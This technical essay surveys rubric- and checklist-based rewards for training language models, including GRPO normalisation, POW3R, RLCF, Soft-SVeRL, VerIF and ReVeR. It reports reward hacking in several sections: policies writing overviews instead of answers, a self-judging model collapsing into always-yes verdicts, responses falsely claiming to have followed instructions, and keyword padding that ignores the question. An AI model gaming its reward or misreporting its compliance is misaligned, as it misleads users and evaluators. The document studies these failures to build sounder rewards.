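| Response | Weighted sum | Lexicographic | All-or-nothing, five items | All-or-nothing, Essential only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −0.16 | +0.31 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
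| B | +0.27 | −0.92 | −0.58 | −1.73 |
| C | +1.34 | +1.51 | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| D | −1.45 | −0.89 | −0.58 | +0.58 |

Unlike the weighted sum, the lexicographic rule reinforces A and discourages B. But D scores only 0.01 higher than B, and their advantages are almost the same. The rule guarantees the order of the responses, but GRPO also uses the gaps between their rewards, and one hard rule can produce a gap of anywhere from 0.01 to 1.99.

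Meeting one hard rule can also make up for failing another, because each counts as 1. If avoiding the pitfall is also a hard rule, B and D each meet one hard rule, and B ranks higher because it does better on the principles, even though it lacks the essential fact.

The tie-break is fairly weak evidence of quality. On the benchmarks that Liu and Wang used, 41 to 42 percent of response pairs tied on hard rules. Among these ties, the principle scores favoured the preferred response 58 to 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When a whole training group ties on hard rules, GRPO still divides by the standard deviation, which turns these unreliable score differences into full-sized advantages.

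### What cancels within a group

The divisor in the weighted sum has no effect under standard GRPO. Let $c_i$ be a response's total before division, $\bar c$ the group's mean total, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the totals, and $Z$ the divisor. Then

$$\frac{c_i/Z-\bar c/Z}{\sigma/Z}=\frac{c_i-\bar c}{\sigma}$$

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any positive divisor shared by every response in the group. In the example, rewards of 2.2, 2.6, 3.6 and 1.0 produce the same advantages as the four fractions. Gunjal and colleagues normalise to make rewards comparable across prompts with different rubrics, but GRPO's standardisation already does this.

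Dividing a score by the total weight matters if training doesn't also divide advantages by the standard deviation, because prompts with more total weight would otherwise tend to have larger advantages. It can also matter when rubric scores are used to select pairs for DPO. For example, Liu and Wang rescale each score to between 0 and 1 and keep a pair only if its scores differ by more than 0.05.

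Subtracting the group's mean also removes the effect of any criterion that all the responses meet or all of them fail, whatever its weight. If no criterion separates the responses, or if different verdicts add up to the same total, the group provides no training signal.

This affects a large part of a typical rubric. Tyagi and colleagues sampled groups of responses from two untrained models on 1,300 prompts. All the responses in a group met 17 to 26 percent of the criteria, and none met another 20 to 33 percent. Together, these criteria made up 45 to 51 percent of the rubric's weight, and the most heavily weighted criteria were about as likely as the rest to be met by all responses or by none.

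Rubric scores can stop separating responses as the policy improves. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports that when all responses in a training group score the same, it is almost always because every response meets every criterion. On tasks the policy can't yet solve, partial credit can separate responses that an exact check would score the same. *ARBOR* (2026), which trains AI agents that search for information, added rubric scores to a reward for the final answer. Among groups where every response got the same answer reward, 32 to 42 percent had differences in the combined reward. The effect was largest where every answer was wrong.

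### Saying the same thing twice

If two criteria always get the same verdict, the weighted sum treats them as one criterion with their combined weight. Adding a reworded copy of the Essential item to the example would raise A's total from 2.2 to 3.2 and leave B's at 2.6, so A would win. Adding a copy of one of the Important items would raise B's total to 3.3 and widen its lead. The ranking of A and B could therefore depend on which requirement the rubric writer happened to repeat.

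Real criteria often overlap, though they are rarely exact copies. In the bicarbonate rubric, separate criteria cover applying the formula, showing the calculation, and using the patient's values. A response that works through the arithmetic is likely to meet all three, which together carry 11 of the 22 positive points. Nobody decided that arithmetic should earn half the positive points, but this weighting is the main reason the response with the dangerous dose scored so well.

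Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, limit this effect by grouping criteria by capability and giving the groups equal weight in the basic reward. A repeated criterion then takes weight only from others in its group. Before averaging, they also standardise the scores on each criterion across the responses, which can magnify the effect of a wrong verdict. If only one response out of 16 is judged to meet a criterion, it gets about +3.9 for that criterion, even if the verdict is wrong. Methods that drop random criteria during training can also limit the effect of repeated criteria by dropping near-duplicates together.

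### Weights that follow the responses

Since half the weight may be on criteria that currently teach nothing, Tyagi and colleagues move some of it to criteria that separate the responses. Their method, POW3R, keeps the human weights but multiplies each by a factor that starts at 1. After each pass through the training data, it updates the factors:

1. For each criterion, it takes the standard deviation of the verdicts on the 16 responses to the prompt. This is 0 if they all get the same verdict and 0.5 if half of them pass.
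2. It divides the result by the weighted average for criteria in the same category, such as truthfulness or visual reasoning, to get a ratio $\rho$.
3. It computes a target of $0.5 + 0.5\rho$, limited to between 0.67 and 1.5, and moves the factor a fifth of the way towards it.
4. It rescales the weights so that every category still has an equal share of the reward.

The lower limit keeps some weight on a criterion that every response meets, which is useful if the policy later starts failing to meet it. But the factors can reverse the order of importance that people chose. For example, a criterion with a weight of 3 can rise to 4.5, while one in the same category with a weight of 5 falls to 3.35.

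POW3R did best in 24 of 30 comparisons across several models and measures. On HealthBench, its policies scored 1.6 to 3.1 points higher than those trained with a fixed weighted sum. The lead was only 0.8 to 2.2 points over fixed weights with balanced categories, so part of the gain came from balancing the categories.

Yang and colleagues got a worse result when they trained on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On HealthBench's harder prompts, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge, POW3R's policy averaged 27.0 percent late in training, against 28.2 percent with fixed weights. With POW3R, the training judge also passed slightly more criteria that the reference judge rejected. They suggest that POW3R puts more pressure on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit. Judge errors could have a similar effect. If the judge guessed at random on a criterion, it would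 pass about half the responses, and POW3R would treat that criterion as one of the most informative in the rubric.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, abandon the sum altogether. They borrow a model from educational testing, in which each response has an unknown quality $z$ and meets a criterion with probability

$$P=\Phi\big(a(z-b)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $b$ is the criterion's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. A small network predicts $a$ and $b$ from the text of the prompt and criterion, and goes on learning from new verdicts during training. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all the verdicts on the response, given a prior assumption that most responses are near average.

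Responses with the same point total can then get different rewards. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, this method raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points compared with the weighted sum. However, the reward does not use the human weights, so a vital safety warning would hardly count if good and bad responses were equally likely to include it. The model also assumes that verdicts are independent for a given quality, and near-duplicate criteria violate this assumption.

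### Written weights or the judge's own weighing

Gunjal and colleagues also use implicit aggregation, in which the judge decides how to weigh the rubric's criteria. The judge reads the prompt, the response and the whole rubric with its category labels, then gives one score from 1 to 10. They rescale this score to between 0 and 1 for training.

A judge that sees the whole rubric can take account of how criteria depend on one another. In a weighted sum, explaining why the first dose should be partial earns the same credit whether or not the response recommends the right dose. The judge can give that explanation little credit if the recommended dose is dangerous. It might also rank A above B because of the Essential label. But its instructions are only to consider the criteria "holistically" and to give lower scores to responses that violate several of them. They don't specify that a missing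 Essential item should outweigh two missing Important ones, so the judge might weigh them differently from one response to the next.

Written weights are easier to audit than an overall score from the judge. If B beats A by 0.4, anyone can find the criteria responsible, change a weight and recompute the scores from the stored verdicts without calling the judge again. None of this is possible if the judge just gives B a 7 and A a 6, and a preference for longer answers could have decided the result.

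Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results with implicit aggregation, and they describe fixed sums as more interpretable but potentially brittle. Another of their experiments suggests that the exact weights may matter less than this debate implies. The policy scored 38.8 percent on HealthBench when the rubrics had no category labels and 37.2 percent when they did. Perhaps a model's labels are a poor guide to which items are essential. If so, a stricter rule for Essential items would help only if someone chose those items more carefully.

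## Training on checklists drawn from each instruction

The bicarbonate rubric depends on a reference answer. Most chatbot requests don't come with one, but they often state much of what a good answer needs. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) wrote checklists for 130,000 such requests and trained a model on them, a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF). The requests come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The resulting dataset, WildChecklists, is public.

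### From a request to a training pair

The policy is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 7 billion parameters. A related model about ten times as large, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, writes the checklists and judges the responses. Each request goes through these steps:

1. Four Qwen models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters answer the request, which gives answers of varying quality.
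2. The 72B model reads these answers and lists the ways a response could fail. It writes each one as a yes/no question with an importance weight from 0 to 100.
3. The policy writes two new responses.
4. The judge scores each response on each question from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the method takes the average.
5. If a program can check the requirement exactly, a model writes one. A pass counts as 100 and a fail as 0, and the method averages this with the judge's score.
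6. The weighted average over all the questions is the response's total.
7. The method keeps the 40 percent of pairs that differ most on at least one question. The response with the higher total becomes the chosen one, and the policy trains on these pairs with DPO.

Despite its name, RLCF is preference training on stored pairs. The policy writes all its responses before training starts, so the judge never scores the updated policy's responses. The policy can therefore only learn tricks that the stored responses already contain, which makes the experiment a mild test of the fourth premise. Training is also short because, if every request supplied a pair, the filter left about 52,000 pairs, enough for roughly 100 updates in two passes through the data.

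One request in the dataset is to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. Its checklist has two questions, each with a weight of 100, on whether the text is in Spanish and whether it is an accurate and complete translation. One response was a correct translation and the other a string of fragments from several languages. When Viswanathan and colleagues prompted the 72B model for a single overall score, it gave both responses 100. The program also passed both. But on the checklist questions, the judge gave the translation 95.2 and the gibberish 0. If the program covered only the first question, the totals would be about 96 and 25.

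The gibberish keeps those 25 points because the method averages the program's wrong score with the judge's correct one. Likewise, a response that fails an exact check still gets 50 on that question if the judge wrongly gives it 100.

Another request asked for a sentence with the word "dense", and both responses were good sentences about a forest. The judge scored them 97.3 and 96.6 on the checklist, so the filter would almost certainly drop the pair. Skywork, a leading preference reward model, scored them 33.1 and 8.0. That gap is nearly as large as the one between its scores for the correct translation and the gibberish, 25.5 and 0. Training on such a pair teaches the policy to prefer one good sentence to another for no clear reason. These examples, which Viswanathan and colleagues picked to make their case, don't show how often each kind of error occurs.

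The judge's instructions open with three general criteria, including whether the response does what the user asked, and the direction to focus on the question being scored comes only later. The score for each question therefore probably includes some overall judgement of the response.

### Gains on instructions with many parts

Viswanathan and colleagues trained the same policy on the same requests using preferences from other sources. These were two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and the 72B judge without a checklist, again averaging 25 of the judge's scores per response.

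| Source of preferences | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| 72B judge, no checklist | 68.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| RLCF | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

IFEval contains requirements that a program can check, and its column gives the percentage of prompts for which the response met all of them under strict marking. The FollowBench column gives the hard satisfaction rate, the percentage of responses that met every constraint in the prompt. InFoBench reports the share of its yes/no questions that responses satisfied. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use more ordinary requests and report win rates against versions of GPT-4.

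The comparison with the plain judge, which had no checklist, is the most useful for testing the second premise, because it used the same model, the same number of scores and most of the same wording. The checklist raised the result by 5 points on FollowBench and 8 on InFoBench. Part of this gain could come from the programs, which the plain judge also lacked, but RLCF without programs still scored 73.8 on FollowBench, 3.5 points above the plain judge.

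Splitting the overall score into fixed qualities helped less than checklists did. In another baseline, the 72B model rated every response on instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. The policy trained on these ratings scored 80.0 on InFoBench, about halfway between the plain judge and RLCF, but only 69.1 on IFEval.

On InFoBench, ArmoRM came within 0.6 points of RLCF without using checklists, even though the benchmark consists of checklists and so should favor RLCF. The methods differed more on FollowBench, where training with either reward model made the policy worse. RLCF's gain was smallest on prompts with one constraint, at 1.2 points, and largest on those with five, at 7.4 points. This fits Viswanathan and colleagues' suggestion that checklists push the policy to attend to the whole instruction.

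The larger model's knowledge alone doesn't explain the gains. When Viswanathan and colleagues trained the policy to imitate the 72B model's answers, its Arena-Hard score fell from 51.3 to 32.6.

### Where reward models did better

The paper's title overstates the results. Skywork beat RLCF by almost 9 points on AlpacaEval, or 4.4 after a correction for response length, and was slightly ahead on Arena-Hard. RLCF was the only method that didn't lower any of the five scores, but its gain on IFEval was just 0.1 points under strict marking and 2.3 under looser marking, which tidies up responses before checking them. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that IFEval results varied somewhat between their trained models, so small differences there are probably noise.

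Fixed importance weights may have limited RLCF on general requests. *Check Your Work* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to checklist items that distinguish between the candidate responses, similar to POW3R. This improved Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 11.8 percent, more than holistic reward models or earlier checklist methods did.

Checklists were also worse at picking the better response in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. They were right on 88.5 percent of the reasoning pairs, against about 98 percent for Skywork and 97 percent for ArmoRM. On safety they were right on 71.4 percent, while both reward models were above 90. This is probably because a checklist drawn from a harmful request lists what the user wanted, so a refusal fails it. Viswanathan and colleagues don't offer RLCF as a replacement for safety training, and they removed toxic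 conversations from their data.

Training with the less accurate scorer gave better results on FollowBench and IFEval. This is possible because DPO needs the scorer to compare two responses from one policy, and RLCF keeps only pairs with a clear difference on some checklist item. A scorer can do this well and still be less accurate on a fixed test set with other kinds of pairs.

Selecting pairs by the difference in their totals gave nearly the same results as selecting them by the largest difference on a single item, as long as the filter discarded 20 or 40 percent of the pairs. When it discarded 90 percent, performance fell sharply under both rules, so training seems to require some of the closer comparisons as well.

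The value of the programs is uncertain. For the main policy, scoring with both the judge and programs gave 75.3 on FollowBench, against 73.8 with the judge alone and 73.6 with programs alone. Strangely, although the programs check format, removing them raised the score on format constraints from 64.0 to 68.7 and lowered the score on content constraints from 66.4 to 55.2. Rules like paragraph counts can't easily explain an 11-point difference on content, so some of it may be chance.

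For the untuned base model, Qwen2.5-7B, however, adding programs lowered RLCF's scores from 55.3 to 51.7 on FollowBench and from 23.1 to 19.4 on Arena-Hard. The latter score is no better than the base model's 19.6 before training. Plain supervised training on WildChat conversations reached 55.8 on FollowBench but did much worse on Arena-Hard.

### Why failed answers make better checklists

A simpler way to get a checklist is to show a model only the instruction, as TICK does. Viswanathan and colleagues compared such checklists on InFoBench with their own, which are written from candidate responses. They judged the checklists for 50 instructions by hand, preferring their own for 56 percent and the instruction-only one for 38 percent. They also found their own checklists more comprehensive and much better at testing one thing per question.

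GPT-4o judged the checklists for all 500 instructions and also preferred those drawn from candidate responses overall, by 51 to 41 percent. But the two sets of marks disagree on the reason, since GPT-4o rated these checklists as less comprehensive and almost the same in how well they separated requirements.

Training gave clearer evidence. With checklists written from the prompt alone, the policy scored 72.8 on FollowBench instead of 75.3. On IFEval it scored 69.5, 3 points below the starting policy. InFoBench scores did not differ meaningfully.

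A checklist written from the prompt alone tends to repeat the prompt. The policy has already had a lot of training in following instructions, so a checklist that restates the request may add little. Failed answers show what goes wrong in practice. On the bicarbonate question, a model given only the prompt might write an item checking whether the response gives a dose for the first four hours, and both 150 mEq and 780 mEq would pass. If the model is also given an answer recommending the full 780 mEq, it is more likely to write an item about the danger of correcting too fast, provided it identifies the mistake.

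Liu and Wang's objection to comparing responses applies only partly here. RLCF has the model list ways to fail, not just differences between the responses, so the list can include a fault that all four share. It could still miss a requirement that neither the prompt nor the responses suggest.

Checklists can also include requirements the user never asked for. In an example from *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025), the user asks which programming language a line of code is written in. A checklist item requires the response to identify the "printf" function as characteristic of C. A response that just says "C" answers the user's question but fails that item. Using this checklist moved a small Qwen judge's scores further from the human scores.

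*CM2* (2026) also uses existing attempts to write checklists, but for AI agents that call tools over several turns of conversation. A model reads a record of an agent's work and writes a checklist for each turn, which costs about $0.10 per record.

### Overviews instead of answers

In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself, which Viswanathan and colleagues took as a sign of reward hacking. This happened even though the policy learned only from stored pairs of its own responses, presumably because overviews were already being rated higher than the responses they were paired with.

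One of their checklists is for a user who asks how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects incident command in the fire service. The five questions are whether the text explains the effects, flows logically, covers several effects, avoids irrelevant information and is concise. An outline with one line on each effect could do well on all five while telling a fire officer very little.

Viswanathan and colleagues responded by adding one "universal requirement" to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. To meet it, a response must directly address the request without excessive or off-topic information, and its tone must suit the context. This item combines two conditions, although they wanted each item to test a single aspect of quality.

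The universal requirement is also just one item in a weighted average. Its weight of 100 brings the total for the dyspraxia questions from 420 to 520, so an overview that satisfied all five original questions and failed the new one would lose 19 percent of the score. A real answer that was wordy and covered only one effect would lose 30 percent and still score lower than the overview. Viswanathan and colleagues don't report how often overviews appeared before or after the fix, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

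### The cost of 25 scores

A checklist with five questions and the universal requirement needs 300 judge scores for one pair of responses. If all 130,000 requests had checklists of that length, the judge would produce 39 million scores. Grading took about 92 hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, while training each model took around three hours on the same kind of machine.

Taking fewer scores per question shortens grading, which took 72 hours with ten scores, 40 hours with five and 32 hours with three. IFEval and InFoBench results hardly changed, but FollowBench results became less consistent with fewer than 25 scores, especially for constraints on content and on the situation the user describes. The extra scores therefore seem to matter most for requirements that are hard to judge.

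Once the pairs exist, other models can train on them without more grading. Viswanathan and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 7B Instruct off-policy, meaning on responses that a different model had written, and both improved.

### Judging responses during training

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained with GRPO, so their judge scored new responses throughout training. Their 56,339 prompts used the same 25 kinds of explicit constraints as IFEval, such as length limits and forbidden words. Programs can check all of these constraints, but the main experiments didn't use programs in the reward. The researchers could therefore measure how much less effective training is when a written checklist and an AI judge replace an exact check.

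The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions from each prompt alone, usually with five to eight questions. One of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models then judged each response by answering the questions, and the reward was the fraction of yes answers. Training on this reward raised the IFEval score of Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, from 73.9 to 84.2 percent with a 20-billion-parameter judge and to 85.0 percent with a 120-billion-parameter judge. Training on the exact checks raised it to 88.9 percent, so the checklists with the larger judge achieved about three quarters of that gain.

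Here, checklists written from the prompt alone worked well on IFEval, unlike in the RLCF experiments. The training prompts contained the same kinds of constraint as the test, which probably helped a great deal. A stronger model also wrote the checklists.

Shorter runs, which stopped after 200 updates, separated errors in the checklist from errors by the judge:

| Source of checklist | IFEval, 20B judge | IFEval, 120B judge |
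| --- | --- | --- |
| The policy before training | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| The true constraints | 85.9 | 86.6 |

A run of the same length with exact checks scored 87.2. With the larger judge, replacing DeepSeek-R1's checklists with the true constraints added 2.6 points, and then replacing the judge with programs added another 0.6. Errors in the checklists therefore lowered the score more than errors by the judge. But these constraints are unusually easy to judge, and the result could be different for medical advice. Training produced no gain when the judge was weak: with a fixed copy of the untrained policy judging responses against DeepSeek-R1's checklists, the score ended at 73.8, where it started.

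### When one overall verdict is enough

Dash and colleagues also asked when a checklist gives a better reward than a single yes or no on the whole response. Suppose the judge passes a met item with probability $p'$ and fails an unmet one with probability $q'$. If the response truly meets a fraction $\bar S$ of its $K$ items, and the judge's errors are independent, then

$$E[r] = (1-q') + (p'+q'-1)\,\bar S, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(r) \le \frac{1}{4K}$$

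where $r$ is the fraction of items the judge passes. More items make the reward less noisy, but they can't remove partial credit. If the goal is a response that meets every requirement, the ideal reward for a near miss is 0, and the checklist gives it much more than that.

The 20B judge's measured accuracy shows how this works out. It passed 87 percent of met constraints, but only 48 percent of responses that met all their constraints when it had to judge them as a whole. It failed 72 percent of unmet constraints and 66 percent of responses that broke at least one. For a prompt with three constraints, these figures give the following average squared errors, measured against a strict reward of 1 or 0:

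| Response | Checklist | Single verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meets all three constraints | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Meets two of the three | 0.50 | 0.34 |

The checklist is far better at recognising a fully correct response but worse at judging a nearly correct one. Whether the result in the second row is a drawback depends on whether the task calls for partial credit.

The 48 percent probably understates how well the judge evaluates whole responses. In an example from Dash and colleagues, a user asks for two science fiction books, and the response offers *1984* and *Brave New World*. The programs pass it because it has the right number of items and the required closing phrase. A judge looking at the whole response might reject it because these novels are often classed as political fiction. The measurements would count that as an error, even though the judge would be considering genre, which the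 programs ignore.

In training, the checklist's advantage depended on the judge. With the 20B judge, the policy scored 84.2 on IFEval when trained with checklists and 80.8 when trained with single verdicts. With the 120B judge, single verdicts did slightly better, scoring 85.6 against 85.0. This limits the second premise, because splitting a judgement into parts helps a judge that has difficulty making it as a whole, but a better judge may gain nothing from it on instructions like these.

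### When the policy judges itself

A separate judge is expensive, so Dash and colleagues also had the policy judge its own responses while it trained. In the simple version of this setup, the IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent in 400 updates while the measured reward rose. Because the same parameters wrote and judged the responses, training could raise the reward by making the verdicts more lenient. They call the end state "always-yes collapse", in which the model passes nearly every checklist item whatever the response contains.

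Soft-SVeRL, the version that avoids this, takes several verdicts on each item and adds three safeguards. First, the model also trains as a judge on examples with known correct verdicts. Second, it trains on its own recent responses, using only items where its repeated verdicts largely agreed. Third, the training objective penalizes yes votes on responses that didn't pass every item. Soft-SVeRL also changes the reward, giving full credit for passing the whole checklist and a scaled-down fraction for anything less.

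With known examples, three verdicts per item and a strong penalty, the policy reached 74.8 on IFEval after 100 updates. Weakening the penalty raised the score to 75.6, probably because a strong penalty also discourages correct yes verdicts. Adding the policy's recent responses raised it to 76.3, and taking eight verdicts per item raised it to 77.0. That is a gain of about 3 points, compared with 10 or 11 with a separate judge and longer training. The method also still needs an outside source to supply the examples with known verdicts.

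## Which checks a program can make and which need a judge

Programs could have checked every constraint in the experiments by Dash and colleagues. Most rubrics mix such constraints with requirements that only a reader can assess. Liu and Wang call a criterion mechanical if a program can determine from the response text alone whether it is met. Mechanical criteria include counts, forbidden words, capitalisation, valid formats and arithmetic. A semantic criterion, such as relevance or sound reasoning, needs a judge to read the response.

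A more useful definition is that a program can make a check when someone can state the rule exactly, so that the program's output determines the answer instead of estimating it. Taken literally, the earlier definition also includes AI judges, because a language model computes its verdict from the text too.

### Sorting one instruction

Suppose a user attaches a report on a city's bicycle-sharing scheme and asks for a Spanish summary of at most 150 words, in valid JSON (a standard data format) and without the word "crisis". The summary should be accurate, and its tone should persuade the council to keep funding the scheme.

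| Requirement | Checked by | Possible difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most 150 words | Program | Whether the JSON field names count as words |
| No "crisis" | Program | A search can't find the same idea in other words |
| Valid JSON | Program | One friendly sentence before the JSON makes it invalid |
| In Spanish | Program, perhaps with a judge | Language detectors only estimate |
| Persuasive tone | Judge | Sensible judges may disagree |
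| Accurate summary | Judge with the report | The response text alone isn't enough |

Checking whether the summary is in Spanish is a borderline case. A language detector can be wrong about short or mixed text, and it doesn't test whether the sentences make sense. Checking accuracy requires understanding meaning, but parts of the check are nearly mechanical. If the report gives the number of riders, a program can compare it with the figure in the summary, once that figure has been located.

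In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) split the checking between a language model and a program when training models to answer questions about images. The language model extracts a value from the response, such as a time or a position, and the program compares it with the reference. The extractor never sees the reference, so it can't copy the right value from it. They also don't let the extractor reduce a complex criterion to "true" for the program to confirm, because the extractor would still be making the judgment.

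On the bicarbonate question, a model could extract the dose the response recommends, and a program could then test whether it falls in an acceptable range. Unlike a search for "150 mEq", this check would fail a response that mentioned 150 mEq but recommended 780, as long as the model extracted the right figure.

### From fixed checks to a judge that runs code

IFEval (2023) made programmatic checks a standard way to test instruction following. It has 25 constraint templates, each checked by a short Python function. By 2025, even some 2-billion-parameter models scored above 80 percent. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues argued that most models had overfitted to those templates. For a new benchmark, IFBench, they wrote 58 other constraints and their checks by hand. One requires two statements for every question, and another requires every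 Nth word to be in French. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50 percent on IFBench.

Hand-written checks cover only the constraints someone anticipated. RLCF, the method in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, instead has a model write a program for an individual checklist item, but only when the model is highly confident that code can decide the item exactly.

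*VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) divides constraints by a fixed rule. Generated code checks length, format and keywords, and a judge, the reasoning model QwQ-32B, checks everything else. The paper's dataset, VerInstruct, has about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. To build it, Peng and colleagues took existing responses, had a model list constraints that each response already met, and added these to the original instruction, which makes impossible combinations unlikely. A script set the length limits from the length of the response, because models are poor at estimating it. Peng and colleagues checked the generated programs by hand and found almost no errors, though the programs only had to check three simple kinds of constraint.

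ReVeR's judge reads the response and the rubric and decides which criteria need code, without a fixed router. It writes one Python program to check those criteria together, then uses the program's output to give its verdicts. Liu and Wang trained the judge on examples from a stronger model, which ran a program in 58.9 percent of them.

In the training examples, 29 percent of the programs crashed or timed out, and the stronger model had no second attempt. The trained judge can run up to three programs, so it can fix a faulty one. If it still has no result, it must judge by reading alone and mark as failed any required property it can't establish.

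### What programs add

Before training, Peng and colleagues tested their split between code and an AI judge on pairs of responses from an earlier benchmark, also called IFBench. When the worse response broke only mechanical constraints, code picked the better one in 60.6 percent of pairs and the judge, QwQ-32B, did so in 31.5 percent. When it broke only semantic constraints, code was right in 13.2 percent of pairs and QwQ-32B in 48.1 percent. Three of the four figures are below the 50 percent expected from guessing, presumably because ties counted as errors.

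They then trained Tülu 3 SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with different parts of the reward removed:

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Programs for mechanical constraints, judge for semantic ones | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Judge for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Judge for semantic constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
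| Programs for mechanical constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |

Multi-IF tests conversations with several turns, and CFBench covers a wide range of constraints. Having the judge also do the programs' checks lowered scores by only 2 to 3 points, much less than would be expected from the gap in the first test. Removing the judge lowered scores much more, and the CFBench score fell below its starting value. About 78 percent of the constraints in the training data are semantic, so with programs alone, most constraints had no effect on the reward.

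Liu and Wang tested ReVeR on pairs of responses to IFEval and IFBench instructions. Its better version picked the preferred response in 83.3 percent of IFEval pairs and 75.9 percent of IFBench pairs. Rubric-ARM, the best judge that only reads the responses, picked it in 70.8 and 65.9 percent. One prompt required at least 15 p's, and ReVeR's program counted them correctly. Rubric-ARM's judge had the same rule but chose the response with too few p's in all six comparisons, once stating that only this response met the requirement.

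These results don't isolate the effect of Python, because Liu and Wang report no version of ReVeR without it, and the judges they compare also differ in their rubrics, training data and base models. Other results suggest that programs help, but only with training. TIR-Judge, which also runs code, scored 83.0 percent on the IFEval pairs. Before training, ReVeR's underlying model could also run Python, but it scored only 70.7 percent on those pairs. On ordinary chat, ReVeR scored 85.4 percent, behind Rubric-ARM at 89.4 percent.

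A judge that can run Python also does worse than a full set of exact checks. When Liu and Wang sampled 16 responses to each IFEval prompt and used the benchmark's own programs to choose the best, the score was 14.6 points higher than for a single response. Choosing with ReVeR achieved 67 percent of that gain. ReVeR has to find the constraints in the instruction before checking them, whereas IFEval's programs are given them.

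Programs are also harder to mislead than judges. A program that checks length counts the words, even if the response claims to be under 100 words. After Liu and Wang trained a policy with GRPO on Rubric-ARM's verdicts, 56 of its 541 IFEval responses ended with an explicit claim to have followed the instructions, compared with one before training. Its strict IFEval score fell from 72.1 to 63.4. Policies trained with ReVeR made at most two such claims.

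### When the program and the judge disagree

If a response breaks a word limit, a program gives it 0, but a judge that can't count well might give it 90 out of 100. Averaging the two, as RLCF does, gives 45. A gate instead sets the score to 0 whenever the program finds a violation. Here 0 is the correct score, because the judge's 90 isn't evidence of how many words the response contains.

Averaging also weakens the incentive to keep to the limit. If another response obeys the limit and the judge gives it 70, it averages 85, compared with 45 for the first response. The gap is 40 points when it should be 100, so other criteria can more easily outweigh the limit.

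The program can also be wrong. In the translation example from RLCF, fragments from several languages passed the program's check, but the judge gave them 0. The table compares three rules on these two cases and two invented ones. In the last column, both checks must pass, so the lower score counts.

| Response | Program | Judge | Average | Program decides | Both must pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
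| Over the word limit | 0 | 90 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Gibberish that passes the language check | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Within the limit, but the judge miscounts | 100 | 20 | 60 | 100 | 20 |
| Within the limit, but the program has a bug | 0 | 90 | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The first and last rows have the same two scores, so no formula can use them to distinguish a real violation from a bug. Which score to trust has to depend on which check is more reliable for that requirement. It is probably better to split the criterion, so that a program alone checks the word limit and a judge alone decides whether the translation makes sense. The judge's miscount would then be harmless, and the gibberish would fail the judge's criterion.

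VerIF scores the mechanical and semantic constraints separately and averages the two scores. Each score is 1 if the response meets all the constraints of that kind and 0 otherwise. A response in the requested style that is too long gets 0.5, as does one of the right length that ignores the style. Multiplying the scores would give both responses 0. Peng and colleagues mention this option but used the average in their experiments.

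Other methods use gates. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) gives a reward of 1 only if the response passes every program, every judged criterion and a separate check that it fulfils the instruction's intent. Yu and colleagues set the reward to 0 for repetition loops or mixed languages, for failing one essential criterion, or for only partly meeting two. Gates have the drawbacks of other all-or-nothing rewards, and they make bugs more harmful. If a faulty program fails every correct response, the policy gets either no signal or a reward only for responses that pass because of the bug.

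### Passing the check without answering

A program can check a constraint correctly and still reward a useless response. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 on programmatic checks alone. Its IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6, but its score on AlpacaEval, which measures general helpfulness, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one example, the prompt poses a pricing problem about a flower shop and requires at least 972 words, several unrelated keywords and some highlighted text. The model's response repeats the keywords in bold over and over and never mentions flowers.

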